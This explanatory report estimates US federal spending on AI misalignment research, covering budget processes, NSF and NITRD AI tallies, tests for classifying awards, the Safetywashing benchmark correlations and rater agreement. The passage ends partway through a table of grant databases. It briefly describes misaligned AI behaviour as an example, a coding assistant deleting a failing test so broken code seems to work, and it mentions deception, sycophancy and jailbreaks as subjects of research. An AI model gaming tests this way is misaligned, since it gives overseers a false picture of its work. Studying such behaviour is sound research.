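# Estimating US Federal Spending on AI Misalignment Research

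## How federal research money moves and where it is recorded

The US government funds artificial intelligence research through about twenty agencies, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Some of that research concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals or behaviour that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant is misaligned if it deletes a failing test so that a faulty program appears to work, but not if it merely lacks the skill to repair the program. No agency publishes a figure for federal spending on misalignment research, so every available total is an estimate.

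Agencies add up their spending on a theme when a law or an order requires it. Executive Order 13859 and later the National AI Initiative Act required this for AI as a whole, according to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across the government. The Act also requires a count for the National AI Research Institutes, a set of university centres, so there is a public figure for their FY2023 funding, $118.5 million. No law or order requires a count for misalignment research. The closest official wording is in NITRD's May budget supplement (NITRD, 2026), where agencies name the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems as one research focus, next to defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but give no dollar amount for it.

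The estimate covers misalignment-focused research, meaning research whose stated aim is to understand, detect, prevent or correct misalignment. Several neighbouring fields overlap with it. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model or why it produced an output. Robustness researchers try to keep a model's performance stable under unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attack. AI control researchers try to keep a system's behaviour bounded and auditable even if nobody trusts the system. Whether a project in these fields belongs in the total depends on its aims, so an estimator has to find the projects and judge them one at a time. The dollar figure listed for each project can also mean different things, depending on the stage at which it was recorded.

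### From request to payment

Each year the President sends Congress a budget request, which Congress may or may not follow (Riddle 2026, *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*). Congress then passes appropriations, the laws that allow an agency to spend up to a stated amount for a stated purpose. Research money typically comes through nine of the twelve regular annual appropriations bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

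Congress's appropriation can differ greatly from the White House's request. For FY2026 the White House requested $3.9 billion for NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to the news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP). An estimate based on the request would have missed more than half of the agency's money. NASA received about $24 billion, nearly $6 billion more than requested, by Riddle's account. For FY2027 the White House again requested a low amount for NSF, $4 billion, which is 54% below the FY2026 level.

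An appropriation is only permission to spend. The FY2026 law for most science agencies came in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year (Zhang 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump's proposed cuts*). The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, then has to release the money. More than a month after most agencies had approved budgets, science agencies reportedly still lacked clearance to spend much of their money, and universities were waiting for funds from grants that agencies had already approved, according to STM's *Science funding slow to come to researchers*. Occasionally an appropriation is cancelled. In FY2025, Congress gave NSF $234 million for large research facilities, designated as emergency funding, but the President cancelled it on the ground that the need was not an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The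 National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

When an agency signs an award with a university, company or laboratory, it makes a legal commitment to pay, called an obligation. Payment follows as the recipient spends. A university, for example, pays its doctoral students and draws the cost from the Treasury, and the last payment on a four-year grant can come five years after the award is signed. An agency's obligations do not rise and fall in proportion to its budget. *NSF turns 75 with its doors closed* (Buntz, 2025) reports that NSF's budget fell 5% in a year while the dollars it committed to grants fell 16%, from $7.4 billion to $6.2 billion. Obligations are the best basis for estimating what the government spends on one narrow kind of research, because they are the earliest figures tied to a named project.

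### Award instruments and their public records

Agencies commit research money through four main legal instruments, and the instrument largely decides how much an outsider can learn about the project.

| Instrument | What the agency does | Where the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays a recipient to do research for a public purpose and stays out of the daily work | USAspending, the government's spending database; for NSF also its own Award Search, with an abstract |
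| Cooperative agreement | Pays on similar terms, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work | The same databases |
| Contract | Buys a product or service for the government's own use | Federal procurement data, which feed USAspending, usually with a short description |
| Other transaction | Negotiates terms outside the ordinary grant and procurement rules | Patchy entries in the federal spending data |

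NSF grants are the easiest to classify. Each record gives the investigator, the dates, the amount and a page or so of plain description, which is enough for a reader to judge whether the project is about misalignment. A contract record may describe the work in only one line. The record of an other transaction agreement sometimes names the manager of a consortium but not the laboratory doing the research.

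The use of other transactions is growing. In May 2026, NSF announced X-Labs, a ten-year, $1.5 billion programme that will use them to pay independent research teams as they reach milestones, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'* (2026). If more money for AI research moves through other transactions, public abstracts may cover less of it.

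Some federal research has no separate award. Scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are government employees paid from the agency's budget. The Department of Energy runs most of its national laboratories through large management contracts, so a search of awards does not show individual AI projects within them. Public award records also leave out classified work. A total compiled from public awards is therefore a lower bound on what the government spends, provided it includes only relevant projects.

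### What the AI tallies contain

The opposite approach is to start from the official AI totals and work down. NSF prepares a crosscut, a tally of its spending on one theme across all its divisions. The AI crosscut in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2026 budget request, splits the money by directorate.

| NSF directorate or office | FY2024 current plan ($M) | FY2026 request ($M) |
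|---|---|---|
| Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| STEM Education | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| Biological Sciences | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar programmes | 1.95 | 24.20 |
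| Integrative Activities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 635.65 | 655.23 |

The total rises by 3.1%, but AI money falls by 17% (arithmetic) at CISE, the computer science directorate and the one most likely to fund misalignment research. The growth comes mostly from biology, geosciences and the physical sciences, where researchers mainly use AI to study other subjects. NSF's description of the theme is also broad. It covers computer vision, robotics, semiconductors, AI in agriculture and the training of AI workers, and it mentions "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" once in a long list.

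A footnote says that the amounts "may have overlap with other topics and programs". If a grant uses machine learning to design proteins, NSF can count it under both AI and biotechnology, so adding the two themes together would count some dollars twice. The overlap does not distort the AI total itself, but it shows that a crosscut is a label that managers apply to existing budgets. The label can cover very different shares of a budget. According to NSF's *National Science Foundation Summary Table*, CISE as a whole had $989.35 million in FY2024 and would have had $346.27 million under the FY2026 request. AI's share of the directorate's budget would have risen from 35% to 82% (calculated), although the dollars labeled as AI would have fallen.

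The NITRD supplement is the source for government-wide figures. Its tables separate core AI, meaning projects that focus mainly on AI, from the AI portion of other computing research such as robotics, large-scale data analysis and cybersecurity.

| Fiscal year | Core AI ($M) | AI within other computing research ($M) | Sum ($M, arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
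| 2025, estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The latest official total is just over $2.8 billion. NITRD published it in May 2026, but it reproduces a May 2025 request that Congress had already largely rejected. The "actual" column for 2024 shows budget authority, the money Congress made available, rather than obligations or payments. In the middle column, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied $979.8 million of the FY2024 amount, or 59% (calculated), mostly for biomedical computing. Misalignment research would more naturally fall under core AI, where NITRD's examples include security problems specific to AI, such as the ability to exploit flaws in a system's goals.

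Official figures for the same agency also differ. NITRD reports $824.9 million of NSF AI research in FY2024 ($550.0 million core and $274.9 million elsewhere), while NSF's own table gives $635.65 million. For the FY2026 request, NITRD's figure is the lower one, at $516.7 million against NSF's $655.23 million. The proposed change in NSF's AI research funding between the two years is therefore a 37% cut by NITRD's figures and a 3% rise by NSF's. A supplemental appropriation explains at most $30.8 million of the FY2024 gap, and the rest presumably comes from different rules about what counts as AI. Since two official totals for AI research at one agency can differ by $189 million, outside estimates of a small subfield should not be expected to agree closely.

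The government-wide total also changes between editions. The previous edition put FY2024 at $2,977.5 million before supplements, based on enacted appropriations, and the new one puts it at $3,911.3 million. NITRD says actual investment in high-priority fields tends to exceed the request because agencies fund more proposals than they planned. Coverage may also explain part of the difference, because NITRD described the older series as nondefense spending, though its contributors already included some Pentagon offices. Defense agencies account for $805.6 million of the FY2024 total in the new tables (our calculation).

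The public figures for FY2027 are less complete. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) has two "frontier initiatives", AI and quantum science. Yet the request would cut NSF's funding of basic AI research by 32%, according to R&D World, as the administration moves AI towards applied work at the energy and defence departments. A 32% cut would leave about $432 million if measured from NSF's own FY2024 tally, or about $561 million if measured from NITRD's tally. Both amounts are calculated from assumed bases. The House subcommittee in charge has proposed a 20% cut to NSF overall, so either amount may prove too low.

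### One programme, several annual figures

Suppose an agency plans to spend $10 million in one year on a new research programme. It makes ten four-year awards of $800,000 each, $8 million in all, and never uses the remaining $2 million. Two years later, it terminates five of the awards, each of which is half spent.

| Counting rule ($M) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
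| Planned budget | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Obligations in the year the agency signs | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Awards spread evenly over four years | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Obligations, less money cancelled by termination | 8 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Awards spread evenly, with terminations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Three careful people could put the programme's first-year cost at $10 million, $8 million or $2 million, even if they agreed entirely on which research to count.

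Most of that spread comes from the treatment of multi-year awards. NSF obligates standard grants in full at the start and continuing grants in instalments, so the rule can vary even within one programme. If an agency makes $8 million of new four-year awards every year, counting them in full or spreading them over their terms gives the same $8 million a year after the first few years. The choice matters a great deal for a programme that is new, growing or about to end. Programmes aimed at misalignment are recent and few, so a single year's figure for them can be misleadingly high or low.

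An agency can also change how it funds grants. NIH proposes to fund all its research project grants in full upfront in 2027, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026), a policy that Congress restricted in the FY2026 law. Suppose an agency has a constant budget of $100 million a year and awards four-year grants that cost $1 million a year each (assumed values). If it pays in instalments, it supports 100 grants at a time and starts 25 new ones each year. In the first year of upfront funding, it still owes $75 million on older grants, and the remaining $25 million pays for about six new ones at $4 million each. The number of grants running that year falls by about a fifth, from 100 to 81, but the number of new awards falls by three quarters. Anyone who tracks a field by counting new grants would therefore report a steep drop in funding, even though the annual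 budget has not changed.

NSF has a much larger unspent sum than the $2 million in the example. According to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, the New York Times reported that the agency had not distributed $1.4 billion that Congress appropriated for research in FY2026, and The Hill put this at 20% of the research budget. That share is consistent with the $7,176.5 million that Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, gives for the account. Two sources told the Times that the administration wanted the money for other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. An NSF spokesman told the Times that the agency had shifted the money towards its own goals, which he said was consistent with the White House's wider plans. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, has asked whether this breaches Congress's power over spending.

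Signs of a slowdown had appeared months before that report. FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports that at a July hearing, a congressman cited data from the tracking project Grant Witness showing 55% fewer NSF grants and 30% less grant money. In September, AIP relayed a Nature report that NSF planned to issue 46% fewer grants in FY2026 than its 2021 to 2024 average, mainly because the White House was withholding $1 billion. These figures come from different dates and measure different things, but they all indicate a decline. Multiplying NSF's FY2026 appropriation by an assumed share for misalignment would therefore substantially overstate the year's awards. The error may partly reverse later, since NSF's research appropriation normally stays available for a second fiscal year, and the agency can obligate in FY2027 money it left unobligated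 in FY2026.

Congress had said that no NSF directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level. Widder finds that all six older research directorates did, losing $860 million in total, while the newer technology directorate gained 46% and the research account as a whole stayed exactly flat. An estimate that assumed computer science kept its old share of the account would therefore be wrong.

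When an agency ends an award early, it cancels the money the recipient has not yet spent. The spending data show the cancellation as a negative obligation in the year it happens, while the original commitment stays in the earlier year. Monte Caseros Total's *Trump ha reducido la financiación de la ciencia* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the administration had ended more than 1,600 active NSF grants worth roughly $1.5 billion, of which recipients had already spent at least 40%. Computer science lost $47 million in unspent money, about 5% of the losses across all directorates (our calculation), while STEM education lost $656 million. On these figures, terminations have probably changed the totals for AI research less than the slowdown in new awards has. Even so, the total for the same list of projects can differ depending on whether an analyst downloaded the data before or after the cancellations.

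### Announcements and company pledges

Government announcements often concern money that no agency has obligated. In August 2026 NSF advertised a dozen funding opportunities worth $1.5 billion, which a spokesperson told FedScoop were "subject to the availability of funds". In July the White House pledged $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, an initiative to apply AI to scientific research. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported that this money is to come out of the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies, so adding it to those budgets would count it twice.

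In October 2026, President Trump announced that a group of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Palantir and Amazon had committed more than $2.4 billion to the same mission, according to Mother Jones. Congress appropriated none of this money and no agency has obligated it, so it is private spending on a federal initiative. The mission is meant to produce breakthroughs in energy, science and national security, and it would include misalignment research only if a company or laboratory set out to do some under that heading. Part of the pledge would appear in federal accounts if a company donated cash to an agency. NSF's budget totals, for example, already include $40 million a year in donations on top of taxpayers' money.

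## What makes a project misalignment research

Whether a project counts as misalignment research depends on its stated aim, and two people can read the same abstract and disagree about what that aim is. One reason is that researchers use "alignment" in several ways. A common definition, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), is the process of keeping an AI system's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its makers or operators intended. But scientists know little about what goals today's systems have, if any, so most of them study only behaviour and take alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". By that standard almost any malfunction, such as a photo app labelling a dog as a cat, is misalignment.

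*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misalignment more narrowly. It calls a system misaligned if the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system causes harm unknowingly, the paper calls that a mistake. For example, an AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "knowingly" loosely, so that it covers a bias the model has absorbed in training. Even so, a reader of award abstracts can rarely tell what a future system will know, and needs rules that can be applied to the text of an abstract.

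### Three tests

The aim test counts an award if the researchers state, as a main goal, that they want to understand, detect, prevent or correct misalignment, whatever their method. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) offers a threshold for "main". The study used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, to measure how far AI safety research deals with racial harm. It scored each candidate paper 1 if the concern was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the primary goal, and kept the papers that scored 2 or 3.

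The technique test classifies awards only by method. An award counts if its main method is on a list that the estimator fixed beforehand, which might include analysis of a model's internals, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) or AI control. The test is quick to apply, and two readers with the same list will usually agree, but the total depends heavily on who wrote the list.

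Under the use test, an award counts if the project, should it succeed, would help someone running a capable system with the wrong goals notice the problem, correct it or contain the system. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a similar questionnaire, in which researchers explain how their work reduces existential risk from advanced AI, directly or through diffuse effects, and describe a future scenario in which the work would help. An estimator has to answer on the researchers' behalf, which involves guesswork. Almost any advance in statistics might help somebody someday, so the estimator should be able to name the specific thing an operator would do with the result.

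The aim test is the closest to the definition of misalignment-focused research, and others can check it against the text. Its weakness is that applicants choose their words to win money. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) warns that researchers have an incentive to frame their work as safety when grantmakers want safety, even if the advances are mostly in general capability. The opposite error is also possible, because an applicant who worries about misalignment may write about "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI to match the wording of the funding call.

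### Seven hard cases

The table applies the tests to a typical abstract of each kind, and the verdicts are judgements. The technique test appears twice, once with a narrow list that follows the scope rules in Silva's study and once with a broad list that follows *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). That paper searched 102,329 conference papers for 216 hand-picked keywords, filtered the matches with a language model and kept 6,442. According to Silva, its safety class includes robustness, uncertainty, verification and explainability.

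| Project | Aim | Technique (narrow list) | Technique (broad list) | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers fooled by altered pixels | No | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reinforcement learning under safety constraints | Usually no | No | Yes | Partly |
| Formal verification of an aircraft controller | No | No | Yes | No |
| Explanations of a radiology classifier | No | No | Yes | No |
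| Analysis of a language model's internal features | Varies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probes for deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Assuming each project were a $500,000 award, the total would be $0.5 million or $1 million by the aim test, $1 million by the narrow list and $3.5 million by the broad list. The use test would give from $1 million to $2.5 million, depending on how generously the reader judged the middling cases.

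An attacker can change an image's pixels so slightly that a person would not notice, yet cause a classifier to give the wrong label. Research on keeping the label correct is about accuracy, but it can also be relevant to misalignment. Future AI agents may choose actions with the help of a neural network that scores them, and an agent that searches hard for high scores could end up choosing actions that the network scores too highly by mistake. Ren and colleagues list this among the arguments for working on the problem. An award passes the aim test if its abstract describes a project built around this connection.

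A detector of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm when an image or situation looks unlike the training data, so that a self-driving car, for example, can come to a controlled stop. This would help with a system whose bad goals show only in new conditions, but the detector would not raise an alarm if the system misbehaved in a familiar setting.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Safety constraints add a limit it must respect, such as a cap on the force of a robot arm. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a broad review of the field, counts control methods for safe physical contact as AI safety. But Silva's study classified papers on a related method, conservative reinforcement learning, as general machine learning, on the grounds that they use safety terms in a different sense. A constraint protects people from wrong goals only if the designer wrote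 the right limit and the system cannot get around it. Some projects study how systems get around such limits, and these pass the aim test.

A formal verification project proves mathematically that an aircraft controller's commands stay within set bounds for every input in a given range. The proof checks the controller against its specification, so it would not reveal a mistake in the specification. Researchers might one day extend such proofs to highly capable systems, but an abstract about one controller gives little reason to assume they will.

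The radiology and language-model projects can both be labelled "interpretability". In the first, software highlights the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis, so that a doctor can check it. In the second, researchers look for patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes how Templeton and colleagues found patterns for deception and power-seeking in a medium-sized language model, and changed its behaviour by strengthening or weakening patterns. Templeton's team claimed only that the approach was plausibly useful for safety. The project passes the use test, because an operator who suspected that a system had the wrong goals would want such a tool. But many abstracts of this kind say only that the researchers want to understand how models work, and those projects would fail the aim test.

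Probes for deception are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect when it gives an answer that it represents as false. Research on these probes passes every test for misalignment research. Wording can still mislead, because a truthful system's statements match the world, while an honest system's statements match its own beliefs, a distinction that Ren and colleagues quote from earlier work. A project on "truthful AI" that only raises factual accuracy addresses a lack of skill rather than misalignment.

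### How far lists of techniques diverge

Silva measured the gap between the narrow and the broad list by matching 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability of narrow or deployed models, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where Silva gave the same label to 81% of the papers.

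Some papers moved the other way, from ethics or explainability into safety. After accounting for them, the broad definition yields about 2.8 times as many safety papers as the narrow one (calculated from Silva's percentages). This ratio compares paper counts, so the ratio for dollars could differ, and it includes only papers that Roytburg and Miller's filter had selected.

Even the narrow class contains little work that is explicitly about misalignment. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva's study confirmed, 35% are on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming and 18% on alignment training. Only 19 papers, or 0.9% (calculated from these counts), are on scheming and deception, control, or "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them). This probably understates the interest in misalignment, since a paper that uses interpretability to look for deception may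 be classified under interpretability. Still, a total can depend heavily on whether it counts all work on techniques such as interpretability.

Delaney and colleagues classified research for a purpose closer to grant-making. They wanted to identify the safety research that companies would neglect, so that governments and philanthropists could avoid duplicating the rest. They collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the single category that fitted best. The papers covered "safe AI development", meaning work that makes large-scale misuse or accidents less likely, which they describe as broader than alignment. The last column of the table below is a judgement about how each category relates to misalignment.

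| Category | Papers | Share | Relation to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Mixed; much of it also makes products more useful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Depends on the project's aim |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Disputed |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Mixed; some test for dangerous knowledge, others for wrong goals |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Direct |
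| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Direct |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Mixed |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Mostly about misuse |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Direct |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Direct |

The four direct categories hold 7 papers, or 9% of the map. Adding human feedback and interpretability brings the total to 57, or 71%. Human feedback is the hardest of the large categories to classify. Its best-known method, training a model towards the answers people rate highest, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more helpful. Research on supervising systems whose work people cannot fully evaluate is in the same category, but is far easier to defend as misalignment research. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research.

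The single-best-fit rule makes the shares add up to 100%, but it hides overlap. A project that makes an AI supervisor harder to trick belongs under both robustness and human feedback, but the map can show it under only one.

### The dispute over robustness

Robustness is the largest class of research that reasonable readers could disagree about counting as misalignment research. Some scholars put much of it inside AI safety. In the review *AI Safety for Everyone*, the largest group of methods includes robust classifiers, adversarial attacks and techniques for carrying performance over to new kinds of data. Definitions can also make robustness hard to separate from alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes robust systems as ones that "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". If alignment means behaving as intended,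 this definition makes robustness a matter of staying aligned in more circumstances.

The best argument for counting robustness research is that a goal is of little use unless it holds in new conditions. When circumstances change, a system can keep its abilities but lose its intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that learns to stop at red octagons rather than at stop signs, and does well until it meets a stop sign of another shape. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* includes "robust training" among its main defences against misalignment, because developers have to work out where a system needs supervision if it is to behave well everywhere. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers must bound the worst case, so the 0.1% of cases in which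 a system fails are more informative than a 99.9% score. Many plans for supervising advanced AI also rely on other AI systems as monitors, which give little protection if the supervised system can fool them.

By contrast, most robustness researchers assume that the system's goal is right. In an image-classification experiment, for example, they know the correct label in advance and measure how often the classifier still produces it after a disturbance. This can't reveal a wrong goal, which a system could also pursue robustly. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes robustness as "often necessary but not sufficient for safety". Shah and colleagues would count a fooled classifier's error as a mistake, and they leave mistakes out of scope. They treat resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as a defence against misuse, because the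 adversary is the user and not the AI system.

Other scholars disagree about what to include. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists resistance to attacks as one of three solutions within safety alignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) leaves out methods for learning under changed conditions to keep its review focused, but calls them promising.

A project counts as misalignment research if the failure it studies is one of goals, where the system competently pursues something nobody wanted, rather than one of skill, where the system becomes less accurate. A reader can apply this test to an abstract by checking whether the researchers propose to measure changes in what a system pursues or only its accuracy under noise or attack. Silva's study used a simpler rule, which classified the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability and the robustness of language models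 and agents as safety. That rule is easier to apply, but it includes every project on jailbreaks, even those that concern only malicious users.

The aim test therefore excludes most classical robustness work from the total. The argument for counting this work is strongest for the minority of projects that study goals or monitors, and those pass the test anyway if the researchers say that is what they are studying.

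### What "Safetywashing" measured

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They suspected that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, actually measured general ability. They called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains "safetywashing."

They began with the scores of dozens of language models on twelve ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. Because it accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, they used it as a capability score. Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% would mean that the more capable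 model was always the safer one, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score lower on safety. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Labelling photographs that are naturally hard to classify | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
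| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Producing answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that software generates | −28.4% |
| PGD | Labelling images after an attacker alters the pixels | −41.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user seems to want | −66.8% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The study treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability.

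This result undermines any rule that includes or excludes all robustness research, since ImageNet-A and PGD are both labeled robustness, yet scores on ImageNet-A rise with capability while scores on PGD fall. It also gives a reader reason to check how a project will measure success. If an applicant promises safer AI and proposes to show it with question-answering scores, the award may mostly pay for better question-answering. By contrast, the larger models of the time were more sycophantic, so research on sycophancy addressed a failure that nobody could expect ordinary progress to remove.

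A low correlation does not make a topic misalignment research. Several social bias benchmarks also had low correlations, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation is not evidence of a benchmark's quality. A project that uses a highly correlated benchmark can still be misalignment research, because researchers can hold the model fixed and test whether their method helps, or may have chosen a poor benchmark. The study did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or hidden backdoors in models, because those areas lacked well-established benchmarks, so it gives no score for interpretability, the largest group in Silva's safety class. The correlations were measured on 2024 models such as Llama 3, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking them as training methods change, so they are a poor basis for sorting awards in 2026 without new measurements.

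### Full, partial and discounted counting

A project may only partly pass a test, so the estimator has to decide how much of its funding to count. Full counting includes the whole amount of every award that passes. Partial counting includes a share based on how central misalignment is to the work. A natural scheme counts none of the award if misalignment is a side note, half if it is as important as the project's other goals, and all if it is the primary goal, although the 50% is arbitrary.

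Discounted counting reduces an award by the portion that presumably advances general capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) uses such a discount in a theoretical model in which AI companies pay fees into a fund for alignment research. In the model, a fraction 1 − ρ of the money speeds up safety and the rest speeds up the race, where ρ is the funded work's correlation with general capability, measured by the method of Ren and colleagues. Applied to awards, this rule gives counted amount = award × (1 − ρ).

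The example below uses four invented awards of $1 million each. Each award's ρ comes from the most similar benchmark in *Safetywashing*, with negative values set to zero.

| Award | Place of misalignment in the project | ρ | Full ($M) | Partial ($M) | Discounted ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for sycophantic answers | Primary goal | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Supervision of stronger models, tested on expert questions | Primary goal | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
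| Robust goals and jailbreak resistance in AI agents | Co-equal goal | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Image classifiers under pixel attacks | Side note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.22 |

Applying both the partial share and the discount gives $1.72 million, while counting every award that mentions misalignment gives $4 million. The discount is the hardest of these rules to defend. A correlation of 0.78 between two rankings of models does not mean that 78 cents of each dollar goes to capability. Kapelko's model also restricts ρ to values between 0 and 1, but the measured correlations go far below zero. Without the adjustment in the table, the formula would count the sycophancy award at $1.67 million. Full counting has the advantage that anybody can check it, particularly if the estimator lists the co-equal projects separately so that others can halve or exclude them.

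### When two readers sort the same awards

Suppose two readers apply the same rule to the same 100 awards.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First reader: no | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 90 of 100 awards, but most of those awards have nothing to do with misalignment. A reader who marked no awards as misalignment research would also agree with the first reader on 90 of the 100.

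Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two readers would reach by chance if each kept to their own rate of saying yes. The first reader says yes to 10% of awards and the second to 12%, so by chance both say yes to 0.10 × 0.12 = 1.2% and both say no to 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%. Expected agreement is 80.4%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

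κ = (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A reader who gives every project the same label gets exactly 0. On the usual scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement.

The two readers disagree more than their totals suggest. The first counts 10 awards and the second counts 12, but only 6 awards are on both lists. At an assumed $500,000 per award, the readers would report $5 million and $6 million. The awards that both accept would total $3 million, and those that at least one accepts would total $8 million.

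Real studies produce similar figures. When a second language model repeated the scoring of how central safety or ethics was to each paper, it agreed with Silva's labels 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva attributes the low kappa partly to a known paradox in which kappa drops when one answer dominates, since 77% of the candidate papers passed. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic that is less sensitive to this, was 0.79. For the 100 awards above, AC1 works out to about 0.88. Kappa is probably the better warning for a rare category, because a high AC1 here largely reflects the 84 awards that nobody would have counted.

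Readers also disagree more about safety than about neighbouring topics. In *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a human and language models sorted 144 workshop papers on trustworthy language technology. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.5 for the "Machine Ethics & Safety" label, against 0.7 or more for robustness. This suggests that readers can recognise a robustness project fairly easily, but that deciding whether to count it in the spending total is harder.

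Practice and discussion help readers agree on what counts. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), three people first labelled 100 papers as about alignment or not, and one pair's kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.79 in a second round. A higher kappa shows only that the readers have come to share a rule, which could be a bad one. It therefore helps to publish the list of awards with each reader's marks, so that anyone who prefers the use test or would count more robustness research can recompute the total.

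## Searching grant databases by keyword

Reading every AI award would take too long, so an estimator can apply the aim test only to awards found by a search. Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), in *Spurring Science*, counted 19,459 federal grants for AI research with start dates between January 2017 and May 2023. At three minutes per abstract, one person would need about 970 hours, or 24 working weeks, to read them all. The estimator can instead search a database for words such as "alignment" and read only the records that match. Some matches will be irrelevant, and some relevant awards won't match, so the estimator has to correct for both errors before turning the list into a dollar figure.

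### What the databases contain

| Database | What one record describes | Text that a keyword search covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF Award Search | An award NSF has made since 1989 | Title, abstract, names, institution, programme | Full proposals; other agencies' awards |
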